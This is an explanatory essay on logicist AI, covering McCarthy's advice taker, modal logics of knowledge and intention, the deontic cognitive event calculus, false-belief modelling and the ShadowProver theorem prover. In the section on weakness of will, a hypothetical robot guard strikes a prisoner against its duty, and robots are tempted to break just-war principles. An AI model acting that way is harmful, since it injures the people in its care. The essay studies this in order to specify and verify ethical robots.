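# Logicist artificial intelligence as a route to artificial persons and ethical robots

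## What logicist AI is and what it set out to build

Logicist artificial intelligence is the branch of AI in which a machine stores its knowledge as sentences of a formal logic and thinks by drawing inferences from them. Its designers work from the top down, writing out what the machine is to believe about the world, what goals it has and, in some projects, what it ought and ought not to do. A general-purpose inference program then works out the consequences, including what to do next. The approach dates from the late 1950s and owes more to John McCarthy, a founder of AI, than to anyone else.

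Some advocates of logicist AI expected it to eventually produce an artificial person. Others want robots whose conduct can be proved ethical, and some of these advocates deny that any such machine could be a person.

### The parts of a logic

A logic has a grammar, which specifies which strings of symbols count as formulas, and a semantics, which specifies when each formula is true. It also has a proof theory, a set of rules for deriving new formulas from old ones by their shape alone. A machine can apply these rules because doing so doesn't require understanding what the symbols mean.

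In propositional logic, the simplest system in common use, letters stand for whole sentences, and connectives such as ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and") and → ("if ... then") join them. The sentence p → q is false only when p is true and q is false. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) works through a proof that if p implies q, then not-q implies not-p.

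1. Suppose p → q.
2. Suppose also ¬q.
3. Suppose, to see what goes wrong, that p.
4. Lines 1 and 3 give q.
5. But q contradicts line 2, so the supposition on line 3 is false: ¬p.
6. So, given line 1, ¬q → ¬p. Hence (p → q) → (¬q → ¬p).

If rain always wets the road and the road is dry, it has not rained. This is an instance of a theorem that is famous because the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, proved it in 1956, at the Dartmouth conference that launched AI. Programs that search for proofs are called theorem provers. Many of them use a method called resolution, whose output hardly anyone can read. Bringsjord and colleagues prefer proofs in which suppositions are made and later discharged, because they want human overseers to be able to follow a robot's reasoning.

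Logicians can also prove properties of a whole logic, such as soundness. A logic is sound if its rules never lead from true formulas to a false one. Anyone who accepts the premises of a proof in a sound logic must therefore accept its conclusion, but soundness does not guarantee that the premises are true.

Propositional logic cannot look inside a sentence. First-order logic can. It has names for objects, symbols for their properties and relations, and the quantifiers ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there is at least one"). McCarthy (1990), in *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense*, gives an example about sterilising a container. A container is sterile if and only if every bacterium in it is dead; whatever is inside a hot container is hot; a hot bacterium is dead. In symbols, the fact about sterility is

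∀x (sterile(x) ↔ ∀y (bacterium(y) ∧ in(y, x) → dead(y)))

If we also know that container a is hot, it follows that a is sterile. Any bacterium in a is hot because a is hot, and so it is dead. This reasoning applies to every bacterium in a, so we can conclude that they are all dead without counting them. McCarthy compared this with Prolog, a programming language built on a restricted fragment of logic, where the obvious program for the same problem goes through the bacteria one at a time.

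Because first-order logic is so general, no program can decide, for every set of axioms and every formula, whether the formula follows. If a theorem prover has run for an hour without finding a proof, it may be about to find one, or none may exist. When the objects are few and known, engineers can replace "everything is F" with "a is F and b is F and c is F". This reduces the problem to propositional logic, where a program can always settle it eventually, and very quickly in some classes of case. Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu call this "encoding down" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*.

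Modal operators also matter for machines that reason about minds and duties. A modal operator is a symbol applied to a whole sentence. For example, B(nurse, t, sterile(a)) means "the nurse believes at time t that container a is sterile". Whether ¬P ("not P") is true depends only on whether P is true, but the nurse may believe that the container is sterile whether or not it is. Symbols for "knows that", "intends that" and "it is obligatory that" are operators of the same kind as B.

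### McCarthy's route to the airport

In 1959 McCarthy published a proposal for the "advice taker", a program that users would improve just by telling it things, even if they knew little or nothing about how it worked inside. The design fits McCarthy's definition of common sense, which a program has if it deduces for itself a wide enough class of the immediate consequences of what it already knows and what it is told.

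The worked example is a trip to the airport. The traveller is at a desk at home, the car is at home as well, and home and the airport are in the same county. As formulas:

```
at(airport, county)    at(home, county)    drivable(county)
at(car, home)          at(desk, home)      walkable(home)
at(I, desk)            want(at(I, airport))
```

The relation "at" holds between a place and a larger place around it, and it is transitive. Since the desk is at home and home is in the county, the desk is in the county. Under the walking rule, if I am at y and a walkable area contains both y and z, I can walk from y to z. The driving rule is similar but also requires the car to be at y and me to be at the car. Under another rule, whoever has gone to z is at z.

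1. Home is walkable and contains the desk and the car, and I am at the desk. So I can walk from the desk to the car.
2. If I do, I will be at the car.
3. The county is drivable and contains home and the airport, and the car is at home. So once I am at the car I can drive from home to the airport.
4. If I do, I will be at the airport.
5. Walking and then driving therefore leads from the way things are now to at(I, airport), which is the goal.
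6. By a final rule, when a sequence of actions leads from the present facts to a goal, the thing to do is the first action in it: do(go(desk, car, walking)).

The inference program takes facts and a goal and produces an action, and it contains nothing about airports. The example also shows why McCarthy wanted inference rather than a big table of answers. The premises don't include "One can drive from home to the airport", so the program has to infer it. A county with a thousand places has nearly half a million pairs, and nobody memorizes a separate sentence for each one.

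Richmond Thomason points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that this is far from an exercise in mathematics. The result may look like a proof, but it draws on causal knowledge, goals and preferences, which are broader and much less tidy than the axioms of geometry.

In *Discussion of the Paper*, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was scathing and suggested that McCarthy's paper belonged in the Journal of Half-Baked Ideas. Some of his objections concerned details, but two have lasted. The first was that a machine with millions of facts in memory has to pick out the few that bear on the problem, a question McCarthy had put off to another paper. The second was that the conclusion of McCarthy's example does not really follow, since a taxi might be cheaper, the flight might leave in ten minutes, or the traveller might do better to cancel.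 McCarthy replied that the example was meant to help people think about kinds of reasoning and was never a practical problem for the program to solve. He said the logic was meant to be faultless, "although its premises cannot be guaranteed", and that the conceptual difficulties already arose in the toy case, so solving them there would make it easy to add complexity.

The reply about premises is fair as far as it goes, since a sound logic guarantees nothing more. But it doesn't resolve the taxi example, because learning one more fact can make a sensible plan a bad one, while adding premises in ordinary logic never removes a conclusion. McCarthy was also too hopeful about complexity. By 1990 he was describing the advice taker as still far from immediately realisable, and he expected that formalising common sense would almost certainly need fundamental conceptual advances.

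Later descriptions of a logicist agent put the same scheme into a loop. The designer gives the agent a knowledge base, an initial set of formulas Δ₀. The agent adjusts it by inference to get Δ₁ and acts. It then senses what has happened, which gives it a new set of formulas Γ₁, and infers Δ₂ from Δ₁ and Γ₁ together. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the agent's life as the series Δ₀, Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on. The inference in each step can be deduction, induction from cases, or reasoning to the best explanation.

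### "Logicist", and what the word excludes

In the philosophy of mathematics, logicism is Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell's programme for deriving mathematics from logic, but AI researchers use the word more loosely. Thomason, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a logicist project applies what the logician Alonzo Church called "the logistic method" to reasoning in some domain, whether arithmetic, medicine or travel. The usage was established enough that Michael Genesereth and Nils Nilsson's textbook, *Logical foundations of artificial intelligence*, begins with an introduction to the "logicist approach to AI".

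The main alternative is learning from data. A learning program gets examples, say the pairs (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9) and (4, 16), and has to find a function that fits them and also gives the right answer for 5. In a neural network, the function depends on many numerical weights, which training adjusts until the outputs come close to the examples. Nobody writes down the system's beliefs, and after training an engineer can't point to a formula inside it as its belief that the car is at home.

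McCarthy preferred sentences because they are modular. Whoever supplies a fact needs to know little about the program that will receive it, and many programs can use the same fact for purposes its supplier never thought of. McCarthy called changing a program's code or editing its database directly "education by brain surgery". Today's language models do much of what the advice taker was meant to do. People improve the models' behaviour by telling them things in plain English, though the models gained this ability from training on text, without axioms.

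McCarthy ranked uses of logic in AI by how ambitious they are. At the lowest level, a thermostat contains no sentences, though people may find it useful to speak of its "belief" that the room is too cold. Many working systems store sentences but reason over them with special-purpose rules, usually for speed. More ambitious systems store first-order sentences and run a theorem prover, but their axioms hold only within the program's narrow domain. McCarthy's highest level was a database of general facts about the world that any program could use, which was still a goal in 1990.

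The case for logic has a strong and a weak version. McCarthy held the strong one. In *The Logic Approach to AI* (McCarthy 1988), a draft position paper, intelligent programs express what they know in logical formulas and infer which actions suit their goals. The weak version is that even if the finished program proves no theorems, a logical account of the reasoning helps its designers understand the problem, and McCarthy thought they would not manage to implement the reasoning without one. Thomason's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls this controversial and cites the products of machine learning as a difficult case, since they typically bear no discernible relation to logic. It is plausible that a logical account helps, and software engineers who write formal specifications rely on something like this idea. But the claim that nobody can build the reasoning without such an account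 now looks false, because learned systems plan trips and explain stories even though no one has written the axioms for what they do.

At a fiftieth-anniversary conference at Dartmouth in 2006, the language researcher Eugene Charniak declared logicist AI moribund and statistics the only promising approach for the next fifty years, while McCarthy and others defended logic. Charniak was right about which approach would produce the capable systems. In *The logicist manifesto*, Bringsjord (2008) proposed that logic-based AI become a field of its own, separate from neural networks and the other paradigms within AI. That makes most sense if logic offers something the others lack, even if their systems are more capable. For Bringsjord, a large part of what logic offers is proof. Tests show that a robot behaved well in the cases its builders tried, but a proof can cover cases that nobody tried, provided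 the formulas describe the robot and its surroundings correctly.

### Persons and well-behaved robots

Both of the programme's larger aims go back to Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz. He hoped that philosophers would one day settle disputes as accountants do, by sitting down with pens and abacuses and saying "Let us calculate." Bringsjord and colleagues place their work on robot ethics in the spirit of this hope, which they describe as a dream of "a universal moral calculus". The idea also bears on minds, because if reasoning is calculation, a device that calculates might reason. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Artificial Intelligence*, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu credit Leibniz with a clear conception of at least modern logicist AI.

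An artificial person here means a machine with all the mental powers that people have, including conscious experience, and not just one that can pass for a person in conversation. John Pollock, an epistemologist who spent much of his career on a reasoning program named OSCAR, thought this was achievable. The summary of *How to build a person* (Pollock, 1989) says that OSCAR's descendants "will literally be persons". Bringsjord, a philosopher and computer scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, disagrees. *Precis of What Robots Can and Can't Be* (Bringsjord, 1994) predicts that machines will pass stronger and stronger versions of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human by its conversation, but that the "Person Building Project" will inevitably fail.

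An ethically competent machine is a different goal, and neither of the following descriptions of it involves consciousness. Bringsjord and colleagues proposed in 2006 that robots should perform only actions they can prove permissible under a formalised ethical code their overseers choose. In RPI's *Teaching Robots Right From Wrong*, Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University, who led a related project for the US Navy, described moral competence as roughly the ability to learn, reason with, act upon and talk about the laws and conventions on which people tend to agree.

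So the ethical aim could succeed even if the personal one fails. For example, a hospital robot's code might forbid withholding pain medication in certain circumstances. If the code and the facts in the robot's memory are right, and the robot acts only on valid proofs, the patients get their medication whether or not the robot has subjective experience. Someone who thinks that only a person can act morally may object that such a robot merely conforms to morality. Bringsjord can accept that, because the aim is correct behaviour and the overseers who chose the code remain the moral agents.

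It could also be possible to build an artificial person that isn't ethical. Human beings are persons, and plenty of them behave badly. A design for a person doesn't have to include an ethics either. In *Pollock on Practical Reasoning*, David Hitchcock judges OSCAR's model of practical reasoning better than the older models based on belief and desire, or on belief, desire and intention, but he still finds it incomplete, calling it "solipsistic", "egoistic" and "unsocial". An agent built to that plan might reason very well about how to get what it wants without considering anyone else, and it could still be a person if Pollock was right about what persons are.

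Building artificial persons and building ethical robots require most of the same logical tools. A robot that must not deceive a patient needs formulas about what the patient believes and what the robot intends the patient to believe. A machine with a full human mental life would need similar formulas about its own beliefs and intentions.

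## Belief, knowledge and intention as logical operators

Formulas about what people know can't treat "knows" as one more relation, like "owns" or "is taller than", between an agent and what the agent knows, though that would be the simplest way to write them. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) shows why in five lines. In its example, Moe owns a certain knife. An agent a, say a detective, knows that the owner of the knife is the killer but doesn't know that Moe is the killer.

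```
1.  K(a, Killer(owner(knife)))     given
2.  ¬K(a, Killer(Moe))             given
3.  Moe = owner(knife)             given
4.  K(a, Killer(Moe))              from 1 and 3
5.  contradiction                  from 2 and 4
```

Premises like these are all true at some point in most murder mysteries, so the fault must lie in line 4. In first-order logic, if two names stand for the same thing, one can replace the other anywhere. Swapping them in "The owner of the knife is tall" doesn't affect whether the sentence is true, but swapping them after "knows that" can make a true sentence false. Logicians call such places intensional contexts. "Intensional" does not mean "intentional", although "intends that" also creates such a context.

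The contradiction matters in practice because, in classical logic, every formula follows from a contradiction. A robot with these three premises in memory could prove that any action is permissible.

One repair keeps first-order logic and makes K a relation between an agent and a quoted sentence, because two names for the same thing can't be swapped inside quotation marks. But a language that can quote its own sentences can usually also form sentences that refer to themselves, such as "The detective knows that this sentence is false". Given a few modest assumptions about knowledge, that sentence leads to a new contradiction, the paradox of the knower. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that a series of stronger first-order schemes for knowledge and belief also proved inconsistent. These failures are the reason for moving to modal operators, which have their own rules.

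### Possible worlds and their cost

The standard account of these operators goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 work. A possible world is a complete way things might be. For each agent a, the logician specifies which worlds a cannot rule out, and K(a, φ) is true when φ is true in all of them. Belief works the same way, except that the real world need not be among the worlds the agent considers possible.

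Suppose the detective has narrowed the suspects down to Moe and Larry.

| World | Owner of the knife | Killer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the real one) | Moe | Moe |
| 2 | Larry | Larry |

In both worlds the owner of the knife is the killer, so the detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer. In world 2 Moe is innocent, so the detective does not know that Moe is the killer. In the real world Moe owns the knife. All three premises are true together because "the owner of the knife" refers to different people in different worlds.

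The cost appears as soon as we ask what else the detective knows. If φ is true in every world the detective can't rule out, and ψ follows logically from φ, then ψ is true in all those worlds too. So the detective knows ψ, however long the proof of it may be. This is the problem of logical omniscience. Braüner (2014), in *Hybrid-Logical Reasoning in the Smarties and Sally-Anne Tasks*, traces it to two principles that standard modal logics share, here written for belief:

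1. Suppose φ → ψ is a theorem.
2. By the rule of necessitation, agents believe every theorem, so B(φ → ψ).
3. By the axiom known as K (no relation to the operator), B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ).
4. So anyone who believes φ believes ψ.

On this account, someone who knows the rules of chess knows whether White can force a win, and someone who knows a 600-digit number and the axioms of arithmetic knows its prime factors. In *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*, Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015) object that such agents would have powers far beyond common sense, or beyond anything physically possible.

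A robot that models people this way would also make dangerous mistakes. A nurse may have read that a patient is allergic to penicillin and that the drug on the tray is a penicillin. A robot that assumes the nurse is logically omniscient will conclude that the nurse already knows about the danger, so it has no reason to speak up. But a tired nurse can easily know both facts without connecting them.

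Another approach does without possible worlds and describes an agent by the inferences it makes. In Kurt Konolige's version, which Solaki discusses, each agent has an incomplete set of inference rules and believes whatever those rules yield. The agent is not fully omniscient, because its rules cannot derive some consequences, but it still believes everything they can derive, even conclusions that take a million steps.

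### The deontic cognitive event calculus

Bringsjord's group at Rensselaer also defines belief and knowledge by inference. Its main logic is the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC), in which "deontic" refers to duty and "cognitive" to states of mind. The event calculus at its core is a set of first-order axioms that describe which conditions events start and stop.

DCEC is a sorted logic, which means that every term has a type, as in many programming languages. The sorts include agents, moments, events, fluents (conditions that can hold at one time and not at another) and types of action, such as eating. When an agent performs a type of action, the result is an action, such as action(jack, eating), and every action is an event. The formula holds(f, t) means that fluent f holds at moment t, and happens(e, t) means that event e happens at moment t. The following operators can apply to formulas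 like these and to formulas that already contain operators.

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P(a, t, φ) | a perceives at t that φ |
| K(a, t, φ) | a knows at t that φ |
| B(a, t, φ) | a believes at t that φ |
| C(t, φ) | it is common knowledge at t that φ |
| S(a, b, t, φ) | a tells b at t that φ |
| D(a, t, Holds(f, t′)) | a desires at t that f hold at t′ |
| I(a, t, φ) | a intends at t that φ |
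| O(a, t, φ, χ) | at t, if φ, then a ought to bring about χ |

S also has a form for public announcements. The time index matters for ethics because what an agent believed and intended when it acted may differ from what it believes now. An earlier version of the logic, in the lecture slides *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* (Bringsjord and Giancola, 2019), also distinguishes an agent's thought about itself as "I" from its thought about someone who happens to be itself. For example, a robot may see in a mirror that some robot is leaking oil without realising that it is the one leaking.

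Govindarajulu and Bringsjord explicitly reject possible worlds. They use a proof-theoretic semantics, in which the meaning of an operator consists in the rules for reasoning with it. In simplified form, some of the rules are:

```
from P(a, t, φ)       infer  K(a, t, φ)
from K(a, t, φ)       infer  B(a, t, φ)
from K(a, t, φ)       infer  φ
from C(t, φ)          infer  K(a, t, K(b, t, φ)), and so on to any depth
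from S(a, b, t, φ)    infer  B(b, t, B(a, t, φ))
```

No rule allows swapping names inside K using an identity that the agent doesn't know, so the knife proof stops at line 3. If the detective learns that Moe owns the knife, "Moe is the killer" correctly follows from what the detective knows.

Some of the rules let a robot infer too much. Whatever an agent perceives, it knows, and whatever it knows is true. Engineers who turn a camera's output into P formulas are therefore treating the camera as infallible. If it mistakes a patient for a pillow, the robot can prove that the patient is a pillow. They would do better to record the output as a belief. Under the rule for telling, a hearer always concludes that the speaker believes what he or she has said, so the hearer can never suspect the speaker of lying.

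DCEC does not analyse knowledge into anything simpler either. *Learning Ex Nihilo* (Bringsjord and Govindarajulu 2019) treats knowledge as justified true belief, with five grades of strength to handle beliefs that are justified but true only by luck. DCEC's rules make knowledge imply truth and belief but leave out justification, so K has to be a primitive.

Proof-theoretic semantics also has a subtler drawback, which is that it rules out the usual way of showing that a logic is sound. That method compares the logic's rules with an independent account of when its formulas are true, and there is no independent account if the rules themselves fix what K means. One can still ask whether the rules are consistent and whether they fit what we ordinarily mean by "knows", but the second question is a matter of judgement and cannot be settled by proof.

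### Omniscience returns

DCEC avoids possible worlds, but its 2017 rules bring omniscience back by another route. If Γ is a set of formulas and Γ ⊢ φ means that φ is provable from Γ, the rule for knowledge is:

```
from  K(a, t1, Γ),  Γ ⊢ φ  and  t1 ≤ t2,   infer  K(a, t2, φ)
```

So an agent knows everything provable from what it knows, and it never forgets any of it. An identical rule covers belief. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord grant that normal humans are not like this, and offer the rules as a model of idealised agents, such as organisations and "more strategic actors".

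This reversed the group's earlier approach. Braüner says that Konstantine Arkoudas and Bringsjord tailored their original rules to avoid omniscience. Under the earlier rules in Bringsjord and Giancola's slides, an agent that believes φ can come to believe ψ only if it also believes φ → ψ. It can therefore fail to believe a theorem because it doesn't believe one of the conditionals needed to derive it. The slides also print a version of the rule in which the conditional need only be true, which would give agents beliefs based on facts they have never heard of. This version may be a misprint.

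The belief rule has another effect that may be worse than omniscience. Suppose a robot believes at noon that the doctor will arrive at one, and at one it sees that the doctor has not arrived. Read literally, the rule keeps the noon belief in place, so the robot now holds two contradictory beliefs. Because everything follows from a contradiction, the robot believes everything from then on. Any working system that uses the rule must either keep mistaken expectations out of the premises or have some way of withdrawing beliefs.

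### What Sally believes

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reasoning about the attitudes of other agents is one of the parts of common sense that McCarthy hoped to formalise. Developmental psychologists have a standard test of this reasoning. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Children are then asked where Sally will look for it when she returns. Most children over four correctly say the basket, while younger children tend to say the box, where they know the marble is. Braüner cites a meta-analysis of 178 such studies with more than 4,000 children, which found that the pattern holds across countries and many variations of the task.

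In *Toward Formalizing Common-Sense Psychology*, Arkoudas and Bringsjord (2008) modelled the test in a forerunner of DCEC, which combined the event calculus with operators for perception, belief and knowledge. They implemented it as an interactive theorem prover, a program that helps its user build proofs. Sally puts the marble away at t1, Anne moves it at t2 and Sally returns at t3. In DCEC's notation, the reasoning goes roughly as follows.

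1. Sally sees herself put the marble in the basket: P(sally, t1, happens(action(sally, put(marble, basket)), t1)).
2. Perception gives knowledge and knowledge gives belief, so she believes that this happened.
3. It is common knowledge that putting a thing somewhere makes it be there. So Sally believes that the marble is in the basket.
4. At t2 Anne moves the marble. The observer sees this and knows that the marble is now in the box. Sally is out of the room, so there is no formula of the form P(sally, t2, ...) about the move.
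5. Conditions last until something ends them, and Sally has no belief that anything has moved the marble. So B(sally, t3, Holds(in(marble, basket), t3)).
6. People look for things where they believe them to be, so Sally will look in the basket.

The observer's memory can hold both the observer's knowledge that the marble is in the box and Sally's belief that it is in the basket without contradiction, because the conflicting sentences are inside different operators. A three-year-old's mistake corresponds to moving a formula from the observer's own knowledge into Sally's beliefs.

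The argument depends most on step 5. In a separate formalisation of the test, Braüner calls the assumption behind this step a principle of inertia, meaning that a belief persists unless the agent comes to believe something to the contrary. The principle is a default rather than a law of logic because it draws a conclusion from the absence of a belief, and Sally could have forgotten the marble.

Braüner criticises Arkoudas and Bringsjord's papers for never printing the full formal proof and for using rules that do not explicitly represent the change of viewpoint from the observer to Sally. He represents this change with hybrid logic, which has names for points of view as well as for things, so that @ₐφ means that φ is true from viewpoint a. An observer can then adopt Sally's viewpoint, reason from it and bring the result back to their own. *Seeing is Believing* instead uses dynamic epistemic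 logic, in which events update a model made of possible worlds. It therefore keeps the possible-worlds semantics that DCEC's designers rejected.

Bolander (2016) includes Arkoudas and Bringsjord's program in a table of those that pass false-belief tests, describing it as an avatar in the virtual world Second Life that handles beliefs about the world but not beliefs about beliefs. The group's later paper, *Logicist Computational Cognitive Modeling of Infinitary False Belief Tasks*, reports simulations for every level of nested belief, such as what Anne thinks that Sally thinks that Anne thinks. Few people can keep track of more than a handful of levels, so this is more an achievement in logic than a model of human psychology.

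*Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems* (Peveler, Govindarajulu et al., 2017) applies the same reasoning to a meeting room with microphones and screens. Someone who steps out while the discussion moves on may return and act on outdated beliefs. The room's software infers what each person has and hasn't heard, and can warn the person who has fallen behind. This is the same kind of false-belief problem as the Sally-Anne test. In both cases, though, the logic starts from formulas about who perceived what, so it is only as reliable as the person or system that supplies them. The formulas could be wrong, for example, about someone who is within range of the microphones but isn't listening.

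### Intending and foreseeing

An agent needs intentions as well as beliefs and desires to settle what it will do. I may want to go to the cinema and to finish a report tonight, but once I intend to finish the report, I stop weighing the two and start looking for my notes. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions lead agents to work out how to achieve them, rule out conflicting plans, and check whether an attempt worked, trying again if it didn't.

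Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, defined intention as a kind of commitment. Their agent aims for some of the worlds it considers possible, and its goals are whatever is true in all the worlds it aims for. A goal p is persistent if the agent believes that p is not yet true and will not give p up until it believes that p has come true or never will. To intend an action is, roughly, to have the persistent goal of having done it knowingly. A fuller version also lets the agent drop the goal when its reason for having it lapses, so someone buying a birthday present can stop if the party is cancelled.

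Defining goals by the worlds an agent chooses creates a difficulty about side effects. Suppose I go to the dentist to have a tooth filled, believing that it will hurt. Filling goes with pain in every world I consider possible, and so in every world I choose, which makes pain one of my goals. Yet nobody would say that I intend to be in pain. Cohen and Levesque reply that the pain is not a persistent goal. If I learn that the dentist uses a good anaesthetic, I drop the goal of being in pain, even though I don't believe that the pain has happened or that it never could. I keep the goal of having my tooth filled. This matches how we ordinarily distinguish intended effects from side effects. But if I could never stop believing that fillings hurt, the definition would count the pain as intended.

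Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treated intention as basic and gave it its own set of possible worlds, alongside those for belief and desire (the B, D and I of the title). Each world is a tree of branching times. The different worlds represent what the agent does not know, and the branches within a world represent its options. They compare this with a decision tree, in which some forks stand for chance and others for choice. A world the agent intends or desires need not be one it believes possible. In the dentist example, an intended world can include a painless filling even if the agent believes that no filling is painless, so the agent can intend the filling without intending the pain, and without changing its belief. Rao and Georgeff also distinguish agents by how firmly they hold to their intentions. A blindly committed agent keeps an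 intention until it believes that it has succeeded. A single-minded one also gives up when it no longer believes success is possible, and an open-minded one gives up when it no longer has the goal.

Under their approach, an agent need not intend side effects that follow from how the world works, but it still intends the logical consequences of what it intends. If ψ follows from φ by logic alone, ψ is true in every world where φ is true, so an agent that intends φ also intends ψ.

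DCEC doesn't use possible worlds, and its published rules don't extend an intention to any of its consequences. From I(a, t, φ) and the agent's belief that φ leads to ψ, we can't infer that the agent intends ψ. This suits an ethics that distinguishes planned harms from those that are merely foreseen, but the rules also leave out inferences they should allow. Suppose a doctor intends to end a patient's pain and the patient's life, and an engineer writes this as a single intention, with the two aims joined by "and". The published rules don't let us derive the intention to end the patient's life, so a program that checks for bad intentions by looking for a proof of one would not find it.

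### From duty to intention, and weakness of will

In DCEC an intention can come from a duty. The rule has three premises:

```
from  B(a, t, φ)                 the agent thinks the situation is φ
      B(a, t, O(a, t, φ, χ))     it thinks it has the duty
      O(a, t, φ, χ)              it really does have the duty
infer I(a, t, χ)                 it intends to do its duty
```

If an agent believes that it is in circumstances φ, believes that it ought to bring about χ in those circumstances, and actually has that duty, then it intends χ. Suppose a robot ought to fetch medication when a patient is in pain, and believes it has this duty. If it also believes that a patient is in pain, it will intend to fetch the medication, even if the patient is only pretending.

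The third premise protects against imaginary duties. If someone persuades the robot that it ought to hurt a patient, the robot will not form the intention, because the duty is not real. This protection depends on the source of the duty formulas. In practice the designers put them in the robot's memory, so the real duties are the ones the designers wrote down. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) uses a stripped-down logic that omits the third premise. In that logic, an agent that believes it has a duty gets the matching goal, even if the belief is false.

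People often believe that they ought to do something and then don't do it. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or akrasia. It is a natural test of the duty rule, and Bringsjord's group supplied a model of it in Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2014), in *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof*. The definition, which they trace to Augustine, has eight conditions. Suppose a robot guard ought to escort a prisoner to a cell but wants to strike the prisoner instead. Striking the prisoner is akratic if:

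1. the guard believes that it ought to escort the prisoner;
2. it desires to strike;
3. striking rules out escorting;
4. the guard knows this;
5. at the moment of action, its desire overrides its belief about what it ought to do;
6. it strikes;
7. it strikes because of the desire;
8. later, it believes that it ought to have escorted the prisoner.

Bringsjord and colleagues call condition 5 humbling because, when people give in, they usually feel a surge of raw emotion, which the researchers despair of capturing in logic. Their "overriding" is purely mechanical. They hold that robots can't be persons and so can't suffer from lust or sloth, but that a badly engineered robot could still have a purely intellectual form of akrasia. They demonstrated the model on two real robots tempted to break the principles of just war. They treat a robot as a fixed base with added modules, which suggests that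 akrasia might arise when one module supplies the desire and another holds the duty.

Now suppose that the guard's duty is real, and apply the rules printed with the definition in Bringsjord and Giancola's slides, taking everything to happen at one moment:

1. The guard has the duty, believes that it has it, and believes that the circumstances call for it. By the duty rule it intends to escort the prisoner.
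2. By another rule, an agent that intends an action perceives itself performing it.
3. Whatever an agent perceives it knows, and whatever it knows is true. So the guard escorts the prisoner.
4. But the guard strikes the prisoner, and it can't do both. That is a contradiction.

So under these rules an akratic agent must be wrong about its duty. Condition 1 allows this because it requires only a belief. But the ordinary case of weakness, in which Jones shouldn't have another drink, knows it and has one anyway, becomes logically impossible. This is close to the view of the philosopher R. M. Hare, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will*, thought it impossible to do one thing while genuinely and in the fullest sense holding that one ought to do another.

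The weak point is probably the rule in step 2, which may have been meant only to make agents aware of what they do on purpose. Without it the contradiction disappears, and the guard can intend to escort the prisoner and still strike. But then proving that a robot intends to do its duty no longer proves that it will. The group sometimes relies on that inference. In the slides' proof that a small Nao robot will dive to save a figure called Bert, the final step infers the dive from the intention to dive. The duty rule makes most sense as a specification for a well-built robot, in which case engineers have to establish separately that the robot carries out its intentions.

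### How ShadowProver searches for a proof

Decades of work have gone into programs that find proofs in first-order logic, so it would be wasteful to start again for DCEC. But there are two bad ways to reuse them. An engineer can turn K and B into ordinary predicates, which is fast but brings back the knife contradiction. Or the engineer can describe all of DCEC, including its rules, in first-order logic and use the prover to work out what can be proved in DCEC. This is accurate, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call it "excruciatingly slow".

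Their own program, ShadowProver, hides the modal formulas from a first-order prover named SNARK. Before each call it replaces every formula that begins with a modal operator by a single new letter, its shadow. The premises of the knife example become

```
A1        ¬A2        Moe = owner(knife)
```

Since A1 and A2 have no parts, there is nowhere to put "Moe" in place of "owner(knife)", and no contradiction follows. The full procedure, as Govindarajulu and colleagues set it out in 2019, alternates between two kinds of work:

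1. Shadow the premises and the goal and pass them to the first-order prover. If it finds a proof, stop.
2. If not, apply every modal rule that fits the unshadowed premises. Also reason forward inside each agent's beliefs, treating them as a smaller problem of the same kind.
3. If this yields nothing new, report failure. Otherwise add the results to the premises and return to step 1.

Suppose John believes that he is happy and believes that he is smiling, and the goal is to show that he believes he is happy and smiling. The shadows of the premises are A1 and A2, and the shadow of the goal is A3. A3 does not follow from A1 and A2, so the first call fails. ShadowProver then derives "happy and smiling" from the contents of John's two beliefs and adds to the premises that John believes it. The shadow of this new premise is A3, the same as the goal's, so the second call succeeds at once.

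In 2019 Govindarajulu and colleagues still listed proofs of the method's soundness and completeness as future work. The published sketch shows why soundness needs checking. The sentences "There is someone of whom the nurse knows that they are ill" and "The nurse knows of everyone that they are ill" contain the same modal part, K(nurse, t, ill(x)), which gets the same shadow in both. If that shadow is a bare letter with no place for x, the two sentences become equivalent, and the prover can conclude that the nurse knows everyone is ill from her knowing that one person is. The working program may well handle variables more carefully than the sketch does. But soundness matters because the group argues for logic on the grounds that overseers can trust what a robot proves.

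### What proof costs

ShadowProver is quick on small problems. In 2017 it took 0.57 seconds to check three of the conditions for two trolley problems of about forty formulas each. Larger problems run into limits that better programming cannot remove. DCEC contains first-order logic, so it is also undecidable, meaning that no program can settle every case. The sketch of ShadowProver assumes a first-order prover that reports failure whenever there is no proof, but no such prover can exist, so in practice an engineer has to set a time limit.

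This affects some safety checks more than others. If a robot may act only after proving that the action is permissible, a timeout keeps it from acting. That can be harmful, but the robot hasn't done anything forbidden. If the robot may act whenever it finds no proof that the action is forbidden, a timeout can let a forbidden action through. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use the second type of check to test both whether an action is forbidden and whether the agent intends a bad effect.

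Designers can make reasoning faster by encoding problems in propositional logic, which is less expressive but decidable. The usual logics of knowledge and belief built on it are also decidable, although hard cases can still take impractically long. This encoding also requires someone to list all the patients and actions in advance.

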